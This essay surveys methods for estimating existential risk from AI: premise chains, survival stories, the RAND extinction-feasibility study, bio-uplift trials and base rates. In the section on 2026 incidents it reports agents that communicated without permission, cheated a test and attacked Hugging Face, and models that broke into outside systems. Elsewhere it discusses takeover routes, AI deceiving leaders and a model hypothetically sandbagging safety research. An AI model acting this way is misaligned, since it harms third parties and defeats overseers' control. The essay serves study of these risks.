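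If premise 3 is true, somebody will probably be tempted to deploy a dangerous system, so he puts the chance of serious damage at 65%. He doesn't go higher mainly because he expects smaller accidents to come first and provoke a response. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and a sixteenth of one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States, so a disaster on that scale would leave people firmly in charge. Premise 5 is that the damage grows until people permanently lose power. Governments might ban or recall the systems in time, but a world that had already let things go so far would be poorly equipped to do so.

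Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that does not quite fit them. The estimate excludes misuse. It is for existential catastrophe, so an estimate of extinction would need a seventh premise, that the systems go on to kill everyone. Carlsmith points out that the systems might gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful services.

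In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to above 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises in the note, but we can use arithmetic to narrow down what must have changed.

| Change to the original figures | Total |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 certain | 7.9% |
| Premises 1 and 2 certain | 9.9% |
| Premise 3 at 80% | 10.3% |
| Premises 3 and 5 at 80% | 20.6% |
| Premises 1 and 2 certain, 3 and 5 at 80% | 39.5% |
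| Premises 3 and 5 at 10% | 0.3% |

Even if it were certain that APS systems are coming and that companies will want to build them, the total would be just under 10%. Carlsmith must therefore also have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, unless he greatly enlarged his allowance for scenarios outside the chain.

The table also shows that disagreement matters most for the premises with low probabilities, because they can raise the total most. Raising premise 3 or 5 to 100% would multiply the total by 2.5, compared with about 1.5 for premise 1 or 4. Raising premise 6 to 100% would barely change it. Two people who disagree only about premises 3 and 5 can reach totals more than sixty times apart, such as 0.3% and 20.6%. The lower figure is close to the 0.38% that the superforecasters gave in 2022, though they were estimating extinction by 2100.

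Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for the premises produced overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. He acknowledged that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind, so the 5% figure is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reverse the method. They list the ways humanity could survive, estimate the chance that each one fails, and multiply those chances, partly to shift the burden of proof. A sceptic can easily call any particular story of destruction speculative, but if they expect humanity to survive, they must also be relying on some story about how that happens.

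The paper describes four stories in which humanity survives. In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. In *alignment*, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In *oversight*, some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. Disaster happens only if all four stories fail.

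Cappelen and colleagues find a weakness in every layer of protection. AI systems that improve their own successors could prevent a technical plateau. A plateau would also have to come at a fairly low level to protect humanity, because millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and its weapons could be dangerous without superintelligence. Sceptics reply that current methods may run short of data or never produce real planning. But those limits might only delay powerful AI by decades, and Cappelen and colleagues are asking about the next few thousand years.

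A ban is hard to achieve because people disagree about whether the danger is real, the rewards of continuing are large, and a country that stops alone leaves its rivals to carry on. A bad accident could overcome all three obstacles. But small accidents rarely lead to bans. Car accidents kill over a million people a year, and cars remain legal. Accidents large enough to lead to a ban are less likely to happen. No ban prompted by an accident has yet lasted a thousand years.

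Alignment doesn't require AI systems to care about people. Systems that were indifferent to people and absorbed in mathematics or space travel would be enough. But companies want AI workers that advance one group's interests against another's, almost any goal uses scarce resources, and people will try to keep control. If a harmlessly indifferent system did appear and left for space, developers would build another that was more useful to them. One critic objected that countries with conflicting goals seldom destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues answer that deterrence prevents this, but only works between rivals of roughly comparable strength.

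Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time, but human supervisors make mistakes and shutdown switches fail. A constant 0.1% chance of disaster each year would add up to a 63% chance over a thousand years. AI could help make AI safer, but the philosophers expect periods when new abilities develop faster than the safeguards, and one such period could be enough to cause a disaster. They also think that developers would respond to any extra safety by building something more powerful.

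The estimates below illustrate attitudes a person might take. Each percentage is the chance that a story succeeds if the stories to its left have failed.

| Attitude | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Puts most hope in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
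| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story and by a factor of 6,561 on the result. A "hesitant pessimist", who gives every story between 5% and 25%, ends up between 32% and 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower end, which is a slip, since 0.75 to the fourth power is about 0.32.)

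Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because their objections make the strong optimist's figures unreasonable. As a simple check, they suppose that the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us. That leaves at least a 20% risk, so keeping the total below 5% requires at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work. The check is sound, but someone could reasonably have that much confidence. Carlsmith's original figures imply about 90% confidence that humanity avoids catastrophe even if APS systems are possible and companies have every reason to build them. His 5% estimate looks rather hopeful when stated this way, but cautious when presented as a chain of six things that must all go wrong.

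The two 5% figures also measure different things. Carlsmith's covers only the period up to 2070. In the survival paper, "destroyed" includes extinction, a population collapse lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes AI systems merely taking political control, which Christiano would count as a takeover.

### A chain with two endings

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use only four probabilities. These economists write p₁ for the chance that AI arrives which can do all economically valuable work better than people, and p₂ for the chance that it then takes over the decisions that matter. If it does, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. The last probability, p₄, is the chance that an AI with good goals to begin with cannot correct them when circumstances change or its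 actions turn out to have lethal side effects. Catastrophe can therefore come early or late:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the early route contributes 12.5% and the late one 6.25%, or about 19% in total. The late route covers AI that behaves well for years and then goes wrong, which Carlsmith's chain doesn't treat separately. The model is cruder in other ways. It assumes that AI with bad or uncorrectable goals always causes extinction or permanent disempowerment once it has taken over, and that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover. The economists acknowledge that they leave out accidents and misuse.

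They then choose values that reproduce well-known people's estimates, but warn against attributing the values to those people. Setting all four values to 50% gives a total near 20%. So do a 100% chance of arrival, a 30% chance of takeover, a 30% chance of bad goals and a 50% chance that good goals cannot be corrected. Someone with the second set of beliefs would worry most about what happens once AI is in charge, and would think staying in control is quite likely. Since four adjustable numbers can reproduce anybody's total, the exercise cannot show whose total is right.

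### Do more steps mean a lower answer?

Suppose a cautious person never gives any step a probability above 80%. Their estimate for the whole catastrophe can be at most 51% with three steps, 26% with six, and about 1% with twenty, even though the actual risk is the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety writer, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Survival stories can be abused in the same way. An optimist could lower the estimated risk just by dividing the ways to survive into smaller pieces, since ten stories at 50% each would bring it down to 0.1%.

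Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide necessary steps. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Its agreement with the longer version is weak evidence, as he admits, because he had the longer version in mind and was trying to be consistent. A better safeguard is to check that when one step is split into two, the probabilities of the new steps multiply to the original probability. Someone who gives premise 3 a 40% chance and splits it into two equally likely steps should give each about 63%.

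A related worry is that the steps are correlated. The formula already allows for this if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, but people find it hard to estimate probabilities that way. For example, there might be an even chance that controlling advanced AI is hard or easy, with premises 3, 4 and 5 each 80% likely if it is hard and 10% likely if it is easy. Each premise then has an average probability of 45%, and multiplying the three averages gives 9%. The correct answer is half of 0.8³ plus half of 0.1³, or about 26%. Once premise 3 has come true, the problem is probably hard, so the probability of premise 4 should rise to 72%. If premise 4 also comes true, the probability of premise 5 should rise to 79%.

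Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 might be too low for this reason, or he might expect governments to act decisively after a trillion-dollar disaster. The survival stories are related in the same way. Cappelen and colleagues note that a conflict between people and AI that defeats alignment also makes oversight harder. Developers also hope to use AI to improve both alignment and oversight, so a model that secretly held back on safety research could weaken both at once. A moderate optimist who gives oversight a 50% chance of working in general should give it a lower chance once alignment has failed.

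These two errors, reluctance to give high probabilities and failure to update on earlier steps, both make the product too low. Carlsmith also sees a reason the product might be too high. His scenario feels to him like one very specific way the future could go, and he suspects that visions of this type usually turn out wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses it with already worry about it.

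### Routes the chain leaves out

A chain of steps also leaves out any catastrophe that skips one of them. In a published comment on the survival stories, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that such omissions make the two methods err in opposite directions. A risk estimate based on the ways humanity could be destroyed is too low if it leaves any out, while one based on the ways humanity could survive is too high if it does the same. He proposes using the first as a lower bound on the risk and the second as an upper bound. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

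Dung's example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman systems, some of them hostile, in which none can seize power because the others would stop it. He argues that adding an "anything else" category does not solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of possibilities they have not thought of. Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle and add his example as a fifth story. They doubt that much else is missing, just as someone who has listed illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the reasons a friend might miss a party. The analogy gives their list too much credit, because people have plenty of experience of friends missing parties but none of a species living alongside superhuman AI.

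*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) provides a way to test both lists. It sorts scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, meant to kill. The categories are nobody, a state, another institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, and AI itself. Every such event fits at least one category, and putting it in the first that fits prevents double counting. An intention to kill some people is enough, so a war that escalates out of control counts as intentional.

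Carlsmith's chain deals mainly with the last heading. Critch and Tsimerman's story for "nobody" begins with people granting robots legal rights and letting them run the economy. Solar panels replace farmland because machines are more profitable than crops, and most of humanity starves. The robots gain power largely because people hand it to them, so the story fits premise 4 poorly. In their story about states, rival countries program "red lines" into fleets of drones, and each breach triggers a larger attack until almost everyone is dead. The drones do what their owners programmed them to do. In another story, a robotics company at war with governments vaccinates its own staff and then releases a pathogen. Carlsmith says openly that his number excludes people misusing AI. That limits its scope without making it wrong, but anyone who quotes it as the whole risk from AI is making a mistake.

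The test reveals a bigger problem with the survival stories, which do not give a strict upper bound. Cappelen and colleagues intend a technical plateau to rule out AI that could help terrorists destroy humanity. But their objections to alignment and oversight concern AI with goals of its own, so someone who estimates those two stories from the objections will overlook an obedient system with a murderous owner. In their reply to critics, they also concede that the United States and China could fight a nuclear war over the race for AI without anyone ever building a powerful system. Humanity might then perish even though the technical plateau story held. Dung's lower bound has a similar flaw, because guesses for the premises that are too high can raise the estimate by more than leaving out routes lowers it.

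The classification is also incomplete in some ways. It leaves out extinction through falling birth rates and a permanent loss of power in which nobody dies, and it gives no probabilities. The routes outside Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate could raise the total risk. If each of the other four headings independently carried a 1% chance of existential catastrophe, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of avoiding all five would be 0.949 × 0.99⁴, and the total risk would be 8.8%.

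Treating the routes as independent is doubtful, since a war could push a government into handing control to AI it does not trust. *We made a map of the doom debate*, a set of posts from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp 2026, avoids this problem by using a tree that divides the future into mutually exclusive scenarios. Each scenario has its own probability and its own chance of catastrophe. Multiplying the two for every branch and adding the results gives the total risk without counting anything twice, but this method requires many more guesses.

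### Evidence from the incidents of 2026

When Carlsmith wrote, he had to argue for most of his premises from general principles. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matched those premises to narrower claims: that AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use, that some will develop goals that conflict with ours, and that some of those systems will seek power. Two sets of incidents from 2026 provide real cases for checking such claims.

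METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from the AI evaluator METR and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be working separately on a cybersecurity test, had communicated without permission, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. According to a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, at least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

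In September, Anthropic assessed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. The models also lacked the safeguards used in released versions. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models dismissed signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A wider search of 481 million found no further cases.

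Premises 1 and 2 are therefore hard to doubt. Companies are already building agents that plan for days, cooperate and break into real organisations' computers, and they have until 2070 to build better ones.

Premise 3 also gains support, but less. Two leading developers produced agents that broke rules in pursuit of a task or a score, even though both companies had strong reasons to prevent this. But the premise is about how much harder it is to build safe systems than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy. The break-ins also happened during tests of hacking ability, in which the agents' task was to attack computers.

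Carlsmith expected warnings like these incidents to come before a trillion-dollar disaster, so his 65% for premise 4 should change in light of the response to them, not just because they occurred. One of the investigators, writing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate Anthropic's own incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. If such investigations became normal, premise 4 would be less likely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants such inquiries to answer, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, which bears on premise 3, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which bears on premise 4.

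These cases provide almost no evidence about premise 5, because none of them tested whether AI systems could keep power against people determined to take it back. Premise 6 is a judgement about what would be lost, so no incident of this kind can settle it.

Suppose someone now treats premises 1 and 2 as certain and thinks incidents like these are twice as likely if premise 3 is true as if it is false. Their odds on premise 3 rise from 2:3 to 4:3, or from 40% to 57%. With Carlsmith's original figures for the other premises, the total comes to 14%. Putting premise 5 at 10% lowers the total to 3.5%, and putting it at 80% raises the total to 28%.

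## Whether AI could physically kill everyone

Carlsmith's chain of premises ends with humanity permanently out of power. Extinction would take a further step, which depends partly on whether AI systems could kill everyone. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon studied that question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written for RAND, an American research institute with a long history of work on nuclear strategy. They assumed that AI was trying to kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, which Carlsmith's premises deal with. They counted only the death of every human being as success.

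In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains the researchers' hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. One good counterexample would refute this. But because of the word "conclusively", a scenario that might well kill everyone doesn't count as a counterexample if the researchers can't determine whether it would.

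### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases

The researchers considered three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions. AI might deceive leaders with propaganda about an enemy or falsified technical data. Or it might take control of the weapons without permission.

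Vermeer argues that some people would survive even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or to contaminate all usable farmland. The fires would cause a nuclear winter, but they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer's team therefore found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. This conclusion depends on the size of today's arsenals, and it doesn't rule out AI starting a war that kills billions.

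The team was less sure about pathogens. Natural plagues have never come close to ending humanity, but Vermeer thinks that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill almost everyone infected, and that AI could spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off once they saw what was happening. The AI would have to find and kill them while the power stations and data centres it depended on were losing their staff. The researchers could not determine whether extinction was likely, and could not rule it out.

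Climate change posed the greatest challenge to their hypothesis. Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a quantity weighing less than the world's annual plastic production would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They kept the hypothesis only because they found it unclear what AI would contribute. Anyone who tried this would have to produce the chemicals on a huge scale while hiding the purpose and effects from governments.

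The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these means:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and nobody stops it
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it are dead.

Vermeer thinks an AI missing even one of the four requirements would fail. He also finds it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets them all, perhaps unintentionally. The last requirement looks the furthest from being met, because existing AI depends on people to run power grids and replace broken hardware. Meeting it would take capable robots as well as more intelligent software, so forecasts of this risk depend partly on expected progress in robotics.

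### The last 0.01%

Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive (0.01% of 8.2 billion is 820,000), and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species eventually.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 7.38 billion |
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

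The first row is the threshold for a global catastrophe, and only the last comes near extinction. The fifth row represents about 812,000 more deaths than the fourth, or 0.01% of the world's population, but that difference could determine whether humanity recovers. The cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to spare several thousand of its own members, so its plan might not have caused extinction even if it had worked perfectly.

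The last survivors are also the hardest to kill, because they are not a random sample. If *r* is the share of people a pathogen reaches and *k* the share of those who die, the number of survivors is

8.2 billion × (1 − *rk*).

If the pathogen reaches everyone and kills 99.99% of them, 820,000 people survive. If one person in a thousand avoids infection, about 9 million survive. Making the pathogen deadlier would then change little, because 8.2 million people would remain even if it killed everyone it infected. This is why the researchers put so much weight on isolated communities. It also helps explain why greenhouse gases came closest to refuting their hypothesis, since a community cannot escape a lethal climate by isolating itself.

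Having enough survivors would not guarantee recovery, however. If the same share of people survived everywhere, 820,000 survivors would mean only 100 in a city that once had a million people, and many would have no one nearby who could grow food or treat an infection. The study acknowledges that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the first one. It also suggests that a determined attacker would combine methods, so nuclear weapons could contribute to extinction even though they could not cause it alone, for example if they were used against places that a pathogen had spared.

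This explains how the 2022 superforecasters could, without contradicting themselves, think an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was much more likely than extinction. The arithmetic doesn't help estimate the risk of an AI takeover in which nobody dies.

### Unknown means and slower routes

The hypothesis covers any tool that AI might have, but the researchers tested only three. A system better than people at science might find others, much as someone in 1900 listing ways to destroy a city would have left out the atomic bomb. Vermeer describes claims that a superintelligence would use new technology, such as nanotechnology, as the most extreme, and says his team doubted that such predictions were useful for policy. That may justify leaving unknown weapons out of the study, but it is not evidence that AI could not invent one. The argument from dispersal still has some force, since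 a new weapon would have to reach the same isolated communities.

The scenarios also assume that people are still running the world when the attack begins. An AI that had already taken control would have a much easier task. It could build robots to maintain itself before harming anyone, and then take decades to find isolated communities. It would also not need to hide its actions. The researchers argue that heating the Earth to lethal temperatures could not happen unintentionally, because the AI would have to conceal it from people. But if people could not intervene, an AI could change the atmosphere for its own purposes and kill them as a side effect, as in ÓhÉigeartaigh's example. The chance of extinction after a takeover could therefore be much higher than the chance that a direct attack on today's world would succeed.

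People might also die out without any attack. An expert quoted by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre that surveys specialists about technology, thinks AI could cause extinction suddenly or through "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose their influence. Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels replacing farmland is an example. Vermeer states that none of the three scenarios his team studied could happen by accident, and the team calls extinction implausible unless someone intends it. Both statements apply only to those scenarios, so they don't contradict the idea of slow displacement.

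In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, another RAND researcher, asks how people would notice if they were handing their ability to shape the future to machines. His concern is the loss of human agency, which falls far short of extinction. Slow displacement would cause extinction only if it continued until even people who grow their own food in remote places had no land left. It is easier to imagine it stopping earlier, leaving people powerless but alive.

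### What AI adds to biological risk today

Researchers have begun to measure how much existing AI helps people do the kind of work needed to make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together represented the main stages of producing a virus. They used a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' safety filters switched off. Participants received no technical instruction and had to work out which materials they needed.

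Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three tasks that made up the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

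The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. Its designers had assumed that 19% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The tasks were also in some ways easier than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the steps into one project.

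AI seems to help much more when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

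Hands-on skill may explain much of the difference between the two results. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. If a lack of hands-on skill is a barrier, machines that do the manual work could remove much of it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists AI's ability to operate automated laboratories as a concern.

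The trial's results are also getting old. Its newest models were GPT-5, which participants could use from 7 August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1, which became available four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. The trial did not include Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, or the 5.1 versions and Claude Opus 5.5, which followed in September. It also did not include the current versions, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

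At least one newer trial has been run, but it was small and involved no laboratory work. The AI company Reflection compared how much its own model, Beam, and a rival, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help, while citing the small number of participants and a significant outlier. Both limitations make the result uncertain, so they cannot support a finding that the models are harmless.

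Experts might also misuse AI. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reported that Anthropic had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using its models for potentially dangerous biological research. Anthropic tests its models for two levels of danger. A model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a *known* chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of *new* ones.

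Anthropic has placed its recent models between the two. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 described the judgement about CB-2 as much less clear than for earlier models. The company reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", according to its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 said the model still had weaknesses that limited its ability to stand in for scarce experts.

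However, the definition of CB-2 has changed. It used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, and now requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for such weapons among the changes to its safety policy. A model could greatly help a competent team without replacing its best scientist, and so not meet the new definition. Mythos 5 may be an example, since Anthropic thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

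Even a model above CB-2 would supply only part of what the RAND scenario requires. Someone would still have to produce the pathogens, spread them worldwide and reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Crossing the threshold should therefore raise estimates of the risk of global catastrophe more than estimates of the risk of extinction.

Safeguards reduce what most users can get from these models. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with strong restrictions on biology, and gives Mythos only to organisations it has vetted. Such restrictions need repeated testing. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) found that the same model can respond differently to the same biology questions on different days. Most models were stable over the month it tracked, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless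 questions to 57%.

Judging when a model has crossed CB-2 is difficult too. To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave people research exercises. In one about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but graders have never rated a report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2. He complains that it is unclear what score would have crossed the threshold, and doubts that these tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

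## Base rates and the chance that the calculation is wrong

A forecaster can start with how often comparable events have ended in disaster, then adjust for how AI differs from them. Surveys, chains of premises and feasibility studies start with AI itself. The comparable events form a **reference class**, and the share that ended in disaster is the **base rate**. If 4 of 100 bridges of one design have collapsed, 4% is a sensible starting estimate of the chance that another bridge of that design will collapse. Suppose an inspector then finds a crack in that bridge, of a kind five times as common in bridges that collapse as in bridges that stand. The odds of collapse rise from 4:96 to 20:96, a probability of about 17%.

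Good forecasters often work this way. For bridges the choice of class is easy, but people disagree about which past events advanced AI resembles.

### Candidate classes for advanced AI

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), collected dozens of base rates for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction. The collection won a second prize in a contest that Open Philanthropy held for essays on AI. Depending on how one interprets and combines the classes, the starting probability of extinction by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. These are the main classes, with figures for a fifty-year period:

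| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New intelligent or invasive species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | Chance that asteroids, biological attacks and so on kill everyone | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction, given that none has caused it so far | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
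| Existing AI systems | Chance of eight billion deaths, extrapolated from past incidents | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to species, because people often explain the worry about AI by comparing species. For example, they point out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. But even a single event, the spread of humans, yields very different base rates.

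| What one counts | Share lost |
| --- | --- |
| Genera of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived | 67% |
| Species of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived | 50% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 16% |
| Species of large animals, averaged over the eight great apes | 6% |
| Species of large animals, averaged over 450 primates | 0.1% |

The last two rows divide the 50% by the number of great ape or primate species, because Freitas-Groff knows of no other ape or primate that has driven a species to extinction. The division makes sense if superhuman AI would be just another clever species. If it would surpass us as far as we surpass gorillas, the undivided figures are more relevant. But large animals are a poor comparison for eight billion people spread across every continent, and unlike those animals, people design the AI that might drive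 them to extinction.

The low figure for other proposed causes of extinction has the opposite problem. It may be too low for AI, because an AI system, unlike an asteroid, might look for survivors. But scientists understand how an asteroid could kill everyone much better than they understand how AI could, so one might argue that AI deserves an even lower figure.

Freitas-Groff counts the inventions that people at the time could reasonably have feared would end humanity. After *n* such inventions and no extinctions, a standard statistical rule puts the chance for the next one at 1 ÷ (2*n* + 2), so nine kinds of invention give 5%. The rule starts from a 50% chance before any evidence, and nine cases are too few to move it far. Another common rule, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, gives 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), or about 9%. With no extinctions to count, much of the answer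 depends on which rule is used. Freitas-Groff suggests treating the estimate from this class as an upper bound, since it ignores everything else we know.

The other two classes are weaker. Existing AI systems have directly killed a few dozen people at most, far too few to extrapolate to eight billion, and Freitas-Groff calls the result uninformative. The product-defect class includes recalls of cars, drugs and meat, most of which have little in common with a catastrophe.

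The estimate also depends on how the classes are averaged. An ordinary weighted average over all of them gives about 4%, while a geometric average, which small numbers pull down much further, gives about 0.03%. Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. For example, someone who starts from a high probability is probably thinking of what humans did to other animals. That defence seems fair, but it makes the collection more useful for finding the source of disagreements than for resolving them.

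Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that superhuman AI would control, based partly on the share that governments and companies hold today. The estimates range from 5% to 60%, well above the estimates for extinction. These figures are shares of resources, not probabilities of disaster, and people might hand the resources over willingly.

### What humanity's survival shows

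For natural disasters there is a more direct record. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if nature often produced disasters that kill everyone. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is

P(survival) = e^(−μt).

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this to rule out high values of μ. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared tightens the second bound to 1 in 870,000. These bounds are consistent with the fossil record of other mammals and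 the dates of past mass extinctions.

Most of the AI estimates are far higher than these bounds. Hubinger's 10% over ten years implies a yearly risk about 150 times the 1-in-14,000 bound. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, about four times the 1-in-87,000 bound. This raises the question of whether humanity's long survival is evidence against the AI estimates.

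The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over the past 200,000 years, so it does not apply to nuclear weapons or AI. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years and with powerful AI for much less. Applying the same method to the four years since ChatGPT came out would rule out, at the one-in-ten level, only a yearly risk above 44%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis to show how quickly a new danger can exceed the natural risk. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, his estimate implies an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times the 1-in-14,000 bound.

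Another problem with the record is that only survivors can look back on it. Suppose a species like ours always took exactly 200,000 years to develop science. Anyone able to study the question would then find 200,000 years of survival behind them, whether the risk had been high or low, so they could learn nothing about the risk from that record.

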